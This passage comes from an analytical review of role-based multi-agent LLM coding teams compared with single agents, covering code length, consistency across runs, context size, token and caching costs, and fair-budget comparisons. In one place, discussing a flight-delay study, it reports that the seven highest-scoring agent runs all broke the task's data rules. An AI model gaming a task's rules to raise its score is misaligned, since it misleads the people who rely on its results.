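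These agents did make the code longer. With GPT-4o, the median program had five lines when the coder worked alone or with only a debugger, and eight when it worked with an analyst or with an analyst and a tester. The programs also had more branches. The pattern was the same on problems that all six set-ups solved, so failed attempts don't explain the extra length.

One HumanEval problem asks for the largest element of a list. The coder alone returned Python's built-in `max`. With an analyst, it wrote ten lines that checked the types, guarded against an empty list and found the largest element with a loop. Those checks might be welcome in a real product, but the problem didn't require them. Such checks can also make a program fail. Dong and colleagues found in 2023 that when their tester caused an error, it was usually by adding exception handling, which stopped the program with an error message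 where the benchmark expected a value.

Ashrafi also reports that adding a debugger to the analyst and coder makes the code simple again, and concludes that the debugger reduces complexity. This is hard to believe because, by the study's own description, the debugger starts only if the program fails the example tests, so on most problems it should leave the analyst and coder's program unchanged. Yet in the largest-element problem, which every set-up solved, the version with a debugger returned the short program. The two set-ups may have used different prompts for the analyst or the coder, and that difference, rather than the debugger, would then explain the shorter code.

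## Do roles make output more consistent from run to run?

Role instructions that add little to the average score could still be worth having if they made results more predictable, and DeepWisdom sells Atoms partly on predictability. The argument is that an early step sets the plan, or a template sets what a document must contain, which limits what later steps can produce.

Output can vary from run to run in correctness, structure or cost without varying equally in all three. A team of agents might produce the same file layout every time but pass its tests in only some runs.

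### What a fixed plan removes

Suppose the tennis club has a planner and a coder build its booking site many times. In 70% of runs the planner correctly puts the overlap check in the database, and in the rest it wrongly puts it in the browser. With the right plan, the code passes the club's tests 90% of the time. With the wrong plan, it still passes 30% of the time because the coder sometimes notices the problem. Overall, 72% of runs pass (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3).

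For a result that is either pass or fail, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which here is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. If $Y$ is 1 when a run passes and 0 when it fails, and $P$ is the plan, the variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid P)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P])$$

The average variance within plans is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.126. The variance between plans is 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.72)² + 0.3 × (0.30 − 0.72)² = 0.0756. So the plan accounts for a bit more than a third of the total variance.

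If the club saves one right plan and reuses it, the second part of the variance disappears. The variance falls to 0.09, because code written from the right plan also varies less from run to run. If the club saves a wrong plan, 70% of runs fail and the variance is 0.21, slightly higher than before.

A planner that writes a new plan on every run leaves both parts of the run-to-run variation in place. It can still plan better than a single agent would, but that benefit is separate from consistency. MetaGPT's architect is a planner of this kind, because its template fixes the headings of the design and the model writes new content under them each time.

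Handoffs between roles reduce consistency. If a team has five handoffs and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed only about 77% of the time. If a failed handoff always breaks the program, a team with the right plan that would otherwise pass 90% of the time passes only about 70% of the time (0.9 × 0.77), which is below the club's original 72%.

### How much a single agent varies

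Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two single-agent harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each combination ten times at the usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for 60,000 task runs in total. The best and worst scores among ten identical attempts at the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

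Even at temperature 0, which should make a model repeat itself, rounding and the way servers group requests slightly change the calculation. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier, and in one harness it cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. On another benchmark, *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of web-development tasks flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

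The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one example, two attempts at the same Django bug matched for 93 tokens. The agent then searched a single file in one attempt and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Early choices clearly matter, so settling them in advance may help, but Bjarnason and colleagues did not test a fixed plan.

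Benchmark totals hide much of this variation because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks cancel out. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times and got a quality score with a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, yet 16 of its 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. The share of tasks with mixed results depends on the tasks and the agent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83, always solved 10 and solved the other 35 only some of the time. The tennis club has one project, so these uncertain tasks matter much more to it than the total.

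### FlowGen's software teams

The oldest direct measurement with roles comes from Lin, Kim and Chen (2024), in *SOEN-101*. (This is a different Lin from the one at Cursor.) Their system, FlowGen, gives GPT-3.5 the roles of requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester, and arranges them in three ways:

- Waterfall goes through requirements, design, code and tests in order.
- Test-driven development writes the tests before the code.
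- Scrum adds meetings in which every role comments, and a "Scrum master" turns the comments into tasks.

In all three, other agents review each document or program, and the developer gets reports of failed tests. Lin and colleagues ran everything five times at temperature 0.8, and the table gives the average pass@1 and its standard deviation. The "ET" benchmarks contain the same problems with many more tests. CodeT is a method without roles.

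| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 alone | Waterfall | Test-driven | Scrum | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 64.4 ± 3.7 | 69.5 ± 2.3 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 75.2 ± 1.1 | 75.7 ± 0.4 |
| HumanEval-ET | 49.8 ± 3.0 | 59.4 ± 2.5 | 60.0 ± 2.1 | 65.5 ± 1.9 | 66.9 ± 0.4 |
| MBPP | 77.5 ± 0.8 | 76.3 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 82.5 ± 0.6 | 79.9 ± 1.3 |
| MBPP-ET | 53.9 ± 0.7 | 51.1 ± 1.7 | 52.8 ± 0.7 | 56.7 ± 1.4 | 56.7 ± 0.9 |

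Lin and colleagues conclude that Scrum is the most stable of their process models, and its average spread is lower than GPT-3.5's (1.25 points against 2.05). But on MBPP-ET, both Scrum and Waterfall varied more than the model alone. Five runs are also very few for estimating spread. With five runs on each side, one standard deviation has to be about three times the other before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only Scrum's advantage on HumanEval is that large.

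The comparison with CodeT is less favorable to roles. CodeT has one model write several programs and some tests, then keeps the program that passes the most tests. Its average spread was 0.75 points, lower than Scrum's, and its pass rates were similar on three of the four benchmarks.

#### Temperature and model version

FlowGen's scores stayed fairly level at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, but so did those of GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 lost 2 to 5 points as the temperature rose, and FlowGen's Scrum version scored 2 to 5 points higher at 0.4 than at 0.8.

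The difference between model versions was far larger. With the two older versions of GPT-3.5, the model alone solved only 20% to 30% of HumanEval, and the oldest solved about 5% of MBPP. Each of the three teams scored about the same with every version. This stability is useful when a provider changes its model without much warning.

The steadier output may not have much to do with roles, though. When Hong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reply only with code, its HumanEval score rose by 22 points, so formatting probably explains part of the collapse in the older versions' scores. A loop that runs the code would catch such errors. In FlowGen, removing the testing stage cut pass@1 by between 17% and 56%, while removing requirements, design or code review had small and inconsistent effects. Lin and colleagues report only averages for these reduced teams, so we can't tell which stage made the output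 steadier.

### The Chalmers comparison

A newer study covers a narrower task, writing unit tests for existing code. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, Agha and Miqdad (2026) compared three designs on 30 programming problems. All three designs used Claude Sonnet 4 at temperature 0.2 and attempted each problem three times, for a total of 270 runs.

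The single agent wrote the tests, ran them and could retry up to three times. The sequential team passed work from a planner to a coder to a tester. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor directed an analyst and a writer, who never communicated directly with each other.

| Design | Runs that passed | Tasks with the same outcome in all three runs | Number expected from the pass rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
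| Single agent | 81.1% | 20 of 30 | 16.2 |
| Sequential | 92.2% | 25 of 30 | 23.5 |
| Hierarchical | 54.4% | 14 of 30 | 7.7 |

The sequential team is clearly the most consistent in the third column, but its extra consistency seems to come almost entirely from its higher pass rate, since an agent that nearly always passes will nearly always repeat its result. The last column shows the share of tasks, $p^3 + (1-p)^3$, that would come out the same way three times if every task had the design's average chance of passing, $p$. The sequential team exceeds that share by less than the other two designs do.

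*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) finds the same link between average and variance when it replays agents' work, and has to remove it before analysing the variance. An agent can also be consistent because it always fails. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to qualities such as speed, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 had no variation in its improvement score over five runs because it scored zero every time.

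The higher pass rate still matters most to a user who just wants working tests. The sequential team failed only seven of its 90 runs, so it must have passed all three attempts on each of the 25 tasks where its outcome was consistent. The single agent passed all three attempts on 18 to 20 tasks. That gap of five to seven tasks out of 30 is suggestive but could be chance. Three of the team's seven failures also happened because the model provider limited requests, which is unrelated to how the agents divide the work.

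#### Why the planner helped

In 87 of its 90 runs, the sequential team's planner wrote inputs and expected outputs before anyone wrote test code. The single agent tended to guess the expected outputs and correct them after a failure. On a problem about interleaving two strings, the single agent succeeded in one of three runs. One of the sequential team's runs passed at the first attempt with less than half the tokens.

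A bad handoff made the hierarchical team fail that problem consistently, in all three runs. Its analyst worked out the right answer, but the supervisor never passed the reasoning to the writer and kept sending the analyst back to repeat it.

The planner wrote a new plan in every run, so the team made a good plan more likely, but the plan still varied between runs. A single agent told to list the expected outputs first might do as well. Agha and Miqdad did not test that, although token use was similar in their comparison, with the sequential team using only 17% more than the single agent. The problems also come from LeetCode, a public site, so the model may have memorized some of the solutions.

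#### Time and cost

The thesis reports that the sequential team had the lowest latency variance, 295.56 square seconds against 603.29 for the single agent and 3,353.04 for the hierarchical team. But this variance is calculated across the 30 tasks within each run, then averaged over the three runs. It shows that the sequential team took similar amounts of time on different tasks, but not that it took the same time when it repeated a task.

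The cost figures do measure variation between runs, and they give a different ranking. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of the average cost per task was $0.0051 for the sequential team (5.7% of its average cost), $0.0073 for the single agent (8.8%) and $0.0103 for the hierarchical team (3.3%). The hierarchical team was the most expensive and the least successful, but its cost varied the least relative to its average.

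Averaging over 30 tasks also smooths out large swings on single tasks. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents repeated each task ten times on the same codebase, and the attempt with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the attempt with the fewest. In the most extreme case, attempts on the cleaner version of one codebase used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens.

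### Variation in how the code is built

No study seems to have measured whether roles make the structure of code more repeatable. Ashrafi's study has only one program per problem from each set-up, so it can't show whether the same team would produce similar code on a second run. Ashrafi also describes an earlier comparison, with only 24 observations, of a single model and a four-agent AutoGen team.

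Indirect evidence suggests that prompts have a weak effect on program structure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.76 for C++ programs written for the same task by the same model, and 0.55 for those written by different models. Using the same prompting strategy raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. The strategies weren't job roles, but a role defined only by a prompt is also a change of prompt.

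Software designs also vary from run to run. In *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026), Claude produced very similar designs when given the same prompt repeatedly, but Gemini did not. Designs that were consistent in meaning could still differ in structure. For example, two plans for the booking site could state the same rules, but one could keep them in a single class and the other could spread them over four.

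Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, describes a structural choice that affected correctness. Agents built the same discussion-board application from one detailed specification in 90 runs, and the application failed its first deployment in 40 of them. One recurring cause was a database module that would not compile in the deployment environment. Runs that happened to pick a different kind of database avoided this problem. An architect's document that named the right database would have removed that source of variation, but so would one more line in the specification.

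More reasoning effort or a different model can also make a single agent more consistent. When Mehta raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.7 by one level, the number of runs with no first-try faults rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, and the cost rose by 9% to 29%. In three repeats of the web-development benchmark *EvoWeb* (2026), the standard deviation of the score was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

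Users can also run an agent several times and keep the best result, as CodeT does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Results typically varied more between runs of one pairing than between the averages of different pairings. Taking the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program, provided that runs that broke the task's data rules were excluded first. The seven highest-scoring runs all broke those rules.

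### What a decisive test would need

The direct evidence on roles and consistency consists of one study of a 2023 model, with five runs per set-up, and one thesis, with three. Neither kept the budget equal across set-ups or separated the effect of having a plan from that of having a planner. TeamBench doesn't provide the missing evidence, although 28.9% of its results changed between seeds.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) came close to the right design in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Each planning model wrote three plans per problem, and every coding model was given the same three plans at temperature 0. Any difference between the three results would come almost entirely from the plan, the second part of the variance in the tennis club's example, but they published only the averages.

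Those averages do show that results depend heavily on the plan. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 175 recent programming problems, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 24.6% alone and 50.1% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. Plans from a weaker model can lower the score. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3% alone and 50.9% with plans from its predecessor. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also dropped from 65.1% to 56.6% when it had to follow its own written plans. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that an incomplete plan can hurt a coding agent more than no plan at all. Committing to a plan before anyone has checked it could make a team reliably worse.

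A proper test would compare four set-ups with the same model and token budget: a single agent, a single agent that writes a plan first, a team that makes a new plan on each run, and a team that reuses one saved plan. The agents would need to write several programs from each plan, so that researchers could separate the variance between plans from the variance between programs written from the same plan.

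The number of runs would also have to be much larger. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine full runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement in the average score. Changes in spread are harder to detect. By a standard approximation, it would take about 17 or 18 runs of each set-up to show that a team had halved the standard deviation of its benchmark score, and many more to show a smaller reduction.

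The results should include how much correctness varies on each task, compared with the variation the pass rate alone would produce. They should also include how similar the programs are in structure, and how much time and token use vary when a set-up repeats the same task.

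## Do roles keep each agent's context small, and at what cost?

Context bloat should be the easiest of the three problems to study, because it can be measured in tokens. Splitting a job among agents can give each one less to read while increasing the total the team reads. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a long context harms an agent's work and how much reading the agents repeat.

### How much damage a long context does

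Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came close to testing length alone. They took short problems, put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the gap with unrelated essays. At 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts word for word on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Blank space in place of the essays also lowered scores. Larger models lost less on code. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval and Gemini lost 1.8. (The figures for Claude 3.5 on HumanEval are identical to its figures for adding up variables, which is probably a copying error.)

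Agents that have to find information for themselves do much worse. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested models on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed fixed while the data grew from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%. One agent read the first 100 products in a shop's catalogue of more than 200 and concluded that nothing matched. But more data also means more exams to find and copy, so even a model with perfect attention might score somewhat lower. The largest setting also exceeds Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context window.

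Multi-turn conversations cause a different problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so length can't be the main cause. The models guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. These errors are closer to role contamination than to bloat. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses in all five models it covers, and the size of the loss on code varies greatly by model.

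*FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages through conversation, gives a rough idea of how much context length contributes to lower scores over multiple turns. Capping Claude Sonnet 4's output at 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000, which keeps the context shorter, raised one of its multi-turn scores from 42.0 to 47.8, compared with 76.1 in a single turn.

#### Shortening the history can backfire

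Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that agents get worse because of the number of steps they take rather than the length of their context. Nine models worked through tasks such as tracking account balances over a series of operations. Success fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell faster when Mittal shortened the history and carried the current state forward. The tasks are artificial and the models are old or small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Still, the result is a reason for caution in any team that passes on summaries, because the shortened history had lost the agent's own earlier working.

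*T1* (2026), a paper on training an agent to use the command line, describes a similar problem in practice. A configuration error caused 98.3% of attempts at a full history summary to fail. The agents then repeated work they had already finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

For coding agents, the benefit of removing old material from the context looks small. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) hid all but the latest ten command outputs from agents fixing real software issues. Across five comparisons, the change in the share of issues resolved ranged from -0.9 to +6.2 percentage points. If old output did great harm, hiding it should have helped more.

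Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, tested what a model needs to see when it edits code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 70 SWE-bench Verified issues that involve several files, without being able to run the code. It resolved 19 when given whole files, averaging 25,426 tokens, and 25 when given only the parts that needed editing, averaging 6,876 tokens. The difference could be chance, and the shorter version also showed the model where to edit, so the safer conclusion is that the model did about as well with roughly a quarter of the text.

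### Forty turns on one booking site

Suppose the tennis club's single agent takes 40 turns to build the booking site, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to its history. On the first turn it reads 1,000 tokens, on the second 2,000, and so on, because it rereads everything each time. The total is

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 1{,}000 \times \frac{40 \times 41}{2} = 820{,}000$$

and its largest context is 40,000 tokens.

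Now give the same 40 turns to four roles with ten turns each. Each role starts from a 2,000-token handoff, which it rereads on every turn, and builds up its own history:

$$4 \times \left(10 \times 2{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times \frac{10 \times 11}{2}\right) = 300{,}000$$

The team reads 63% less, and no agent's context exceeds 12,000 tokens. The saving is large because the amount of rereading grows with roughly the square of the history's length, so four short histories require much less rereading than one long one.

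If the four roles share a broadcast chat, as in AutoGen's group chat, the saving disappears. Each speaker has to read all the previous turns, so the total is again 820,000 tokens and the largest context, on turn 40, is 40,000. A manager that reads the chat to pick each speaker would roughly double the total.

Long handoffs and extra turns can reduce or eliminate the saving from separate contexts. Yang and colleagues gave some of their agents up to about 14,000 tokens of retrieved code. If each handoff in the example were that long, the team would read 780,000 tokens, nearly as much as the single agent. Extra turns arise because a new agent often has to reopen files that the previous one had already read. If each role took more than 17 turns instead of ten, the team would read more than the single agent.

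### How caching changes the bill

Model providers charge less for the part of a prompt that they have recently processed. Yang and colleagues write the cost of a run as

$$U + cC + pO$$

where *U* is the number of new input tokens, *C* the number of input tokens read from the cache and *O* the number of output tokens. The prices *c* and *p* are relative to the price of a new input token. In the price lists they cite from Anthropic and OpenAI, *c* is between 0.025 and 0.1, and *p* is 5 or 6. They also cite data on 8,058 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache.

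With *c* at 0.1, the input costs in the tennis club's example look like this:

| Set-up | Input tokens | Largest context | New tokens | Cached tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 820,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 780,000 | 118,000 |
| Four roles, separate contexts | 300,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 252,000 | 73,200 |
| Four roles, broadcast chat | 820,000 | 40,000 | 154,000 | 666,000 | 220,600 |

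The broadcast chat now costs nearly twice as much as the single agent, although both read the same number of tokens. A cache works only from the start of a prompt up to the first difference. If each agent's prompt opens with its own role instructions, the agents can't reuse one another's cached text, and each pays full price for the whole conversation once. (The table assumes that they speak in a fixed rotation.)

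The team with separate contexts is still cheapest, but its saving has fallen from 63% to 38%. Writing three handoffs of 2,000 tokens each, at five times the input price, adds the equivalent of 30,000 input tokens to the team's cost and cuts the saving to about 13%, which two extra turns per role would eliminate.

*FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens processed. The single agent's model therefore still has to work from 40,000 tokens on the last turn.

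#### Why trimming one agent's history can cost more

A single agent could also keep its context short by deleting old material, but any deletion breaks the cache from that point on. Suppose the agent deletes *B* tokens, *S* tokens follow them in the prompt, and *R* requests remain. By Yang and colleagues' calculation, the deletion saves money only if

$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S$$

In one example where cached text costs a tenth as much as uncached text, deleting a 1,000-token output that has 5,000 tokens after it takes 45 more requests to break even.

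Hiding all but the latest ten outputs changes the prompt on every turn, so the agent incurs this penalty each time. Without a cache discount, the method cut costs by 19% and 25% for two models. With cached text at a tenth of the price, it raised costs by 116% and 87%. Agents also took more steps in response to the missing information.

A fresh agent avoids most of the penalty because it starts a new prompt, and only its handoff and its own work are billed at full price. Dropping old material therefore costs little when the role changes.

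### CodeDelegator's disposable coders

Fei and colleagues published CodeDelegator in January 2026. They use the term "context pollution" for the way debugging traces from one subtask crowd the context during the next. Their system has one long-lived agent, the Delegator, which plans the job and never writes or runs code. Each subtask goes through four steps:

1. The Delegator writes a specification. It contains the goal, references to the data that the subtask needs, and the names and types of the expected outputs.
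2. A new agent, called a Coder, starts with an empty history. It writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, up to 20 times.
3. The Coder returns its outputs, a short summary and, if it failed, a diagnosis. The system discards the rest of its history.
4. The Delegator accepts the result, starts another Coder with a better specification, or changes the plan.

In the tennis club's project, the pages of errors from the failed library installation would stay in the context of the Coder that encountered them and be discarded with it. The Delegator would read a line or two about the outcome.

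The agents also keep separate working states. Accepted outputs stay in a lasting workspace as live Python objects, while each Coder's variables disappear when it finishes. If one Coder cleans a table of prices, the next receives the table itself, not a description of it. Sam-Bodden's work suggests why this matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 of 45 questions about how pieces of code behave when it had the source, but only 4 when it had a prose summary. Summaries by a leading model were no more useful than those by a very small one.

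#### What the ablation separates

Fei and colleagues tested the system on MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks that involve files, GitHub, the note-taking service Notion, a web browser and a database. All versions ran on DeepSeek V3.2.

| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| CodeDelegator | 38.4% |
| Without the structured state | 33.7% |
| Without the structured state or the separate roles | 27.9% |
| Ordinary single agent that acts by writing code | 26.4% |
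| Ordinary single agent that makes tool calls | 25.8% |

Replacing the structured state with plain messages lowered performance by 4.7 points, and merging the two roles as well increased the loss to 10.5 points. The structured state and the role separation therefore contributed similar amounts, and little of the advantage remained without them. On database tasks, however, the agent with ordinary tool calls outperformed CodeDelegator, 52.4% to 41.7%.

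Merging the roles removes both the clean contexts and a planner that can inspect each result and order a retry. The budgets also differ. The ordinary single agents could take at most 200 steps, while the Delegator could send out 100 rounds of work with up to 20 attempts each. Fei and colleagues report context lengths only for the single agents in their pilot study, so the paper doesn't show how short the team's contexts were or how many tokens the team used in total.

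#### Results by difficulty

On the airline customer-service tasks from the pilot, Fei and colleagues compared CodeDelegator with the single agent that acts by writing code:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Single agent | CodeDelegator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 82.4% | About the same |
| Medium | 20 | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| High | 13 | 26.9% | 30.8% |

They conclude that separating roles becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. The table only partly supports this. With four runs per task, the gain on the hardest tasks is two runs out of 52. The largest gain came on tasks of medium difficulty, the only group in which the pilot found no clear link between a longer context and failure. Perhaps the Delegator's retries helped more there than the shorter contexts did.

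### Where teams spend their tokens

The MetaGPT and ChatDev papers report total token use, but not which stages use the most. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) logged every model call while ChatDev used GPT-5 to build 30 programs, from a Fibonacci generator to a chess game.

| Stage | Tasks where it ran | Share of those tasks' tokens | Input tokens within the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
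| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Completing unfinished code | 6 | 26.8% | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 80.2% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 60.8% |
| Writing the first draft | 30 | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 60.4% |

Code review used about seven times as many tokens as writing the first draft, because the programmer and reviewer agents pass the full code back and forth. Input tokens made up 53.9% of the average task's total. Salim and Khatoonabadi interpret this as a "communication tax", the overhead of agents repeatedly sending each other large contexts.

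That interpretation is doubtful without a single agent for comparison. In Cognition's example of a Devin task, the model read about 3 million tokens and wrote 21,000, so input was over 99% of the total. By that standard, ChatDev's agents read very little for the amount they write, as one would expect from a system that starts each phase with a short context. If output and reasoning tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, they account for about four fifths of ChatDev's bill, so shorter reviews would save more money than shorter contexts.

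#### Waterfall, V-model and agile teams

The order of work also affects the total. In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) used MetaGPT to build three kinds of team. The waterfall team goes through each phase once, the V-model team pairs each development phase with a matching kind of test, and the agile team works in repeated short cycles. Each team built 11 small programs with four inexpensive models, for 132 runs.

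| Process | Median tokens | Median time | Median share of manual tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 13,720 | 118 s | 100% |
| V-model | 29,783 | 226 s | 90% |
| Agile | 30,787 | 450 s | 40% |

The token counts are uncertain because the medians in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The text gives 16,142 tokens for waterfall, 39,630 for the V-model and 30,408 for agile. In both sets, waterfall used at most about half as many tokens as agile, but its typical program failed every manual test. The statistical evidence for the difference in failures is weak, and Ha and colleagues call agile's advantage in quality tentative.

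Their study also can't show whether roles protect an agent from a long context, because even the largest run used 53,212 tokens in total, which would fit easily in a single context.

#### A task graph that changes during the work

MetaGPT did badly in a newer comparison. Mieczkowski and colleagues built LATTE, in which a Lead agent draws up a graph of subtasks and four Workers claim those that are ready. Workers can add subtasks they discover, and the Lead can reassign stalled work or order a check. Each Worker receives only its own subtask and the ones directly before it, while the Lead receives the graph and the messages but not the Workers' full histories.

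The study ran 300 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on three tasks: analysing a dataset, fixing eight planted bugs, and extending a text-processing library.

| Team of five | Accuracy | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 min |
| Peers with no leader | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 min |
| Leader and workers, no graph | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 min |
| Graph fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 min |
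| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 min |

MetaGPT used 2.7 times as many tokens as LATTE, so its documents and subscriptions did not keep its total low. On the library job, MetaGPT averaged 707,000 tokens and LATTE averaged 98,000. The peer agents, which coordinated by broadcasting messages, used 792,000 tokens on the bug-fixing job, compared with LATTE's 227,000. They also overwrote each other's work an average of 35.4 times per trial, compared with 4.3 for LATTE.

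The comparison is somewhat unfair to MetaGPT. Mieczkowski and colleagues used the original 2023 version, which saved files where its architect's design put them and not always where the tests expected them. It also had to plan the bug fixes before running any code. The token figures cover only successful trials, and MetaGPT had few successes on the library job.

The comparison with the fixed graph comes closer to isolating the benefit of changing the plan, but some of the fixed-graph team's extra tokens come from calling every Worker in every round, whether or not there was work to do. The study also didn't test a single agent, so it can't show whether LATTE used fewer tokens than one agent would have.

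### When a smaller context is worth a larger total

Separate contexts help most clearly when a stage produces a lot of text that later stages don't need, and a short, exact handoff can contain what they do need. Debugging and searching are examples. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) similarly reports that reusing material from earlier tasks helps coding agents only when the material is compact and correctly selected. Review benefits less because the reviewer has to read the same code as the programmer. For a club's booking site, the better reason to have a separate reviewer is to avoid contamination, since 40,000 tokens is not much for a current model.

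A team that reads more in total can still be worthwhile when the material won't fit in one context, as in Anthropic's research system, but there are other ways to keep a context short. On LOCA-bench's tasks with 128,000 tokens of data, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% alone. It solved 49.3% when it could write programs that called the tools and returned only the processed result, and 26.7% when it ran in Anthropic's agent framework, where it could start subagents. Zeng and colleagues saw it launch many subagents without the tools they needed, use up its context on the useless results, and then start the task over alone.

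Evidence from large repositories is mostly missing. CodeDelegator's benchmarks cover customer service and tool use, and the three studies of software teams used small programs. Yang et al. and Sam-Bodden used real repositories but not teams of agents. None of these studies ran a team and a single agent on the same large codebase while recording each agent's largest context and its new, cached and output tokens. None counted how often one role reopened files that another had already read. In the booking-site example, which set-up is cheaper depends on that number, and it could be much higher in a large codebase.

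## Do role-based teams beat a single agent with the same model and budget?

In the tennis club's example, four roles with separate contexts cost slightly less than one agent, but only because the team took the same 40 turns. Real teams usually make more calls and use several times as many tokens. When a team beats a single agent, the extra tokens may explain the win better than the roles do. A fair test therefore gives the single agent the same model and budget.

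### How a second attempt can pass for teamwork

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science coding problems. A single agent solved 62.9%, and a team of an analyst and a coder solved 62.3%. A "cascade", in which the single agent tries first and the team takes over only if the single agent fails, solved 71.2%.

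The team was no better than the single agent, yet adding it gained 8.3 points, because every failed problem got another attempt. If attempts succeeded independently with probability *p*, and something could recognise a correct one, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If attempts failed independently, two attempts that each solve 62.9% of the problems would together solve 86%. The real gain is smaller because attempts tend to fail on the same problems.

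Gao and colleagues did not test whether sending the failures back to the same single agent would have gained as much. The cascade also relies on the benchmark's tests to identify failures, and a tennis club has no such tests. The method does save money where a reliable check exists. On HumanEval, the cascade scored slightly higher than the team and used about a third as many tokens (722 against 2,101 per problem, counting output tokens twice).

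When results can't be checked reliably, Gao and colleagues have a model rate each request's difficulty, then send the hard ones to a team and the rest to a single agent. On a mix of grade-school and competition mathematics, this scored two points higher than sending every problem to the team, at half the cost. But requests to a software team would be harder to sort than these two kinds of problem, which are very easy to tell apart. In one version of the test, the rater sent all 60 competition problems to the team and 96% of the grade-school problems to the single agent.

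### Agyn's four job roles

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) reports a good result for a team with conventional job roles. A manager decides who works next and passes on all messages. A researcher explores the code and writes a task specification, an engineer makes the change and opens a pull request, and a reviewer comments on it and approves it or asks for revisions. Each agent has its own workspace. The manager and researcher run on GPT-5, and the engineer and reviewer run on GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for code.

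Agyn's team of agents resolved 72.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Benkovich and Valkov compare this with mini-SWE-agent, which resolved 65.0%, or 37 fewer tasks, with GPT-5 at the same reasoning level. But OpenHands, a general-purpose agent platform, resolved 71.8% with GPT-5, three tasks fewer than Agyn. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs of one agent can differ by more than two percentage points, so a three-task gap, or 0.6 points, could be chance. Whether the team appears to beat a single agent therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline.

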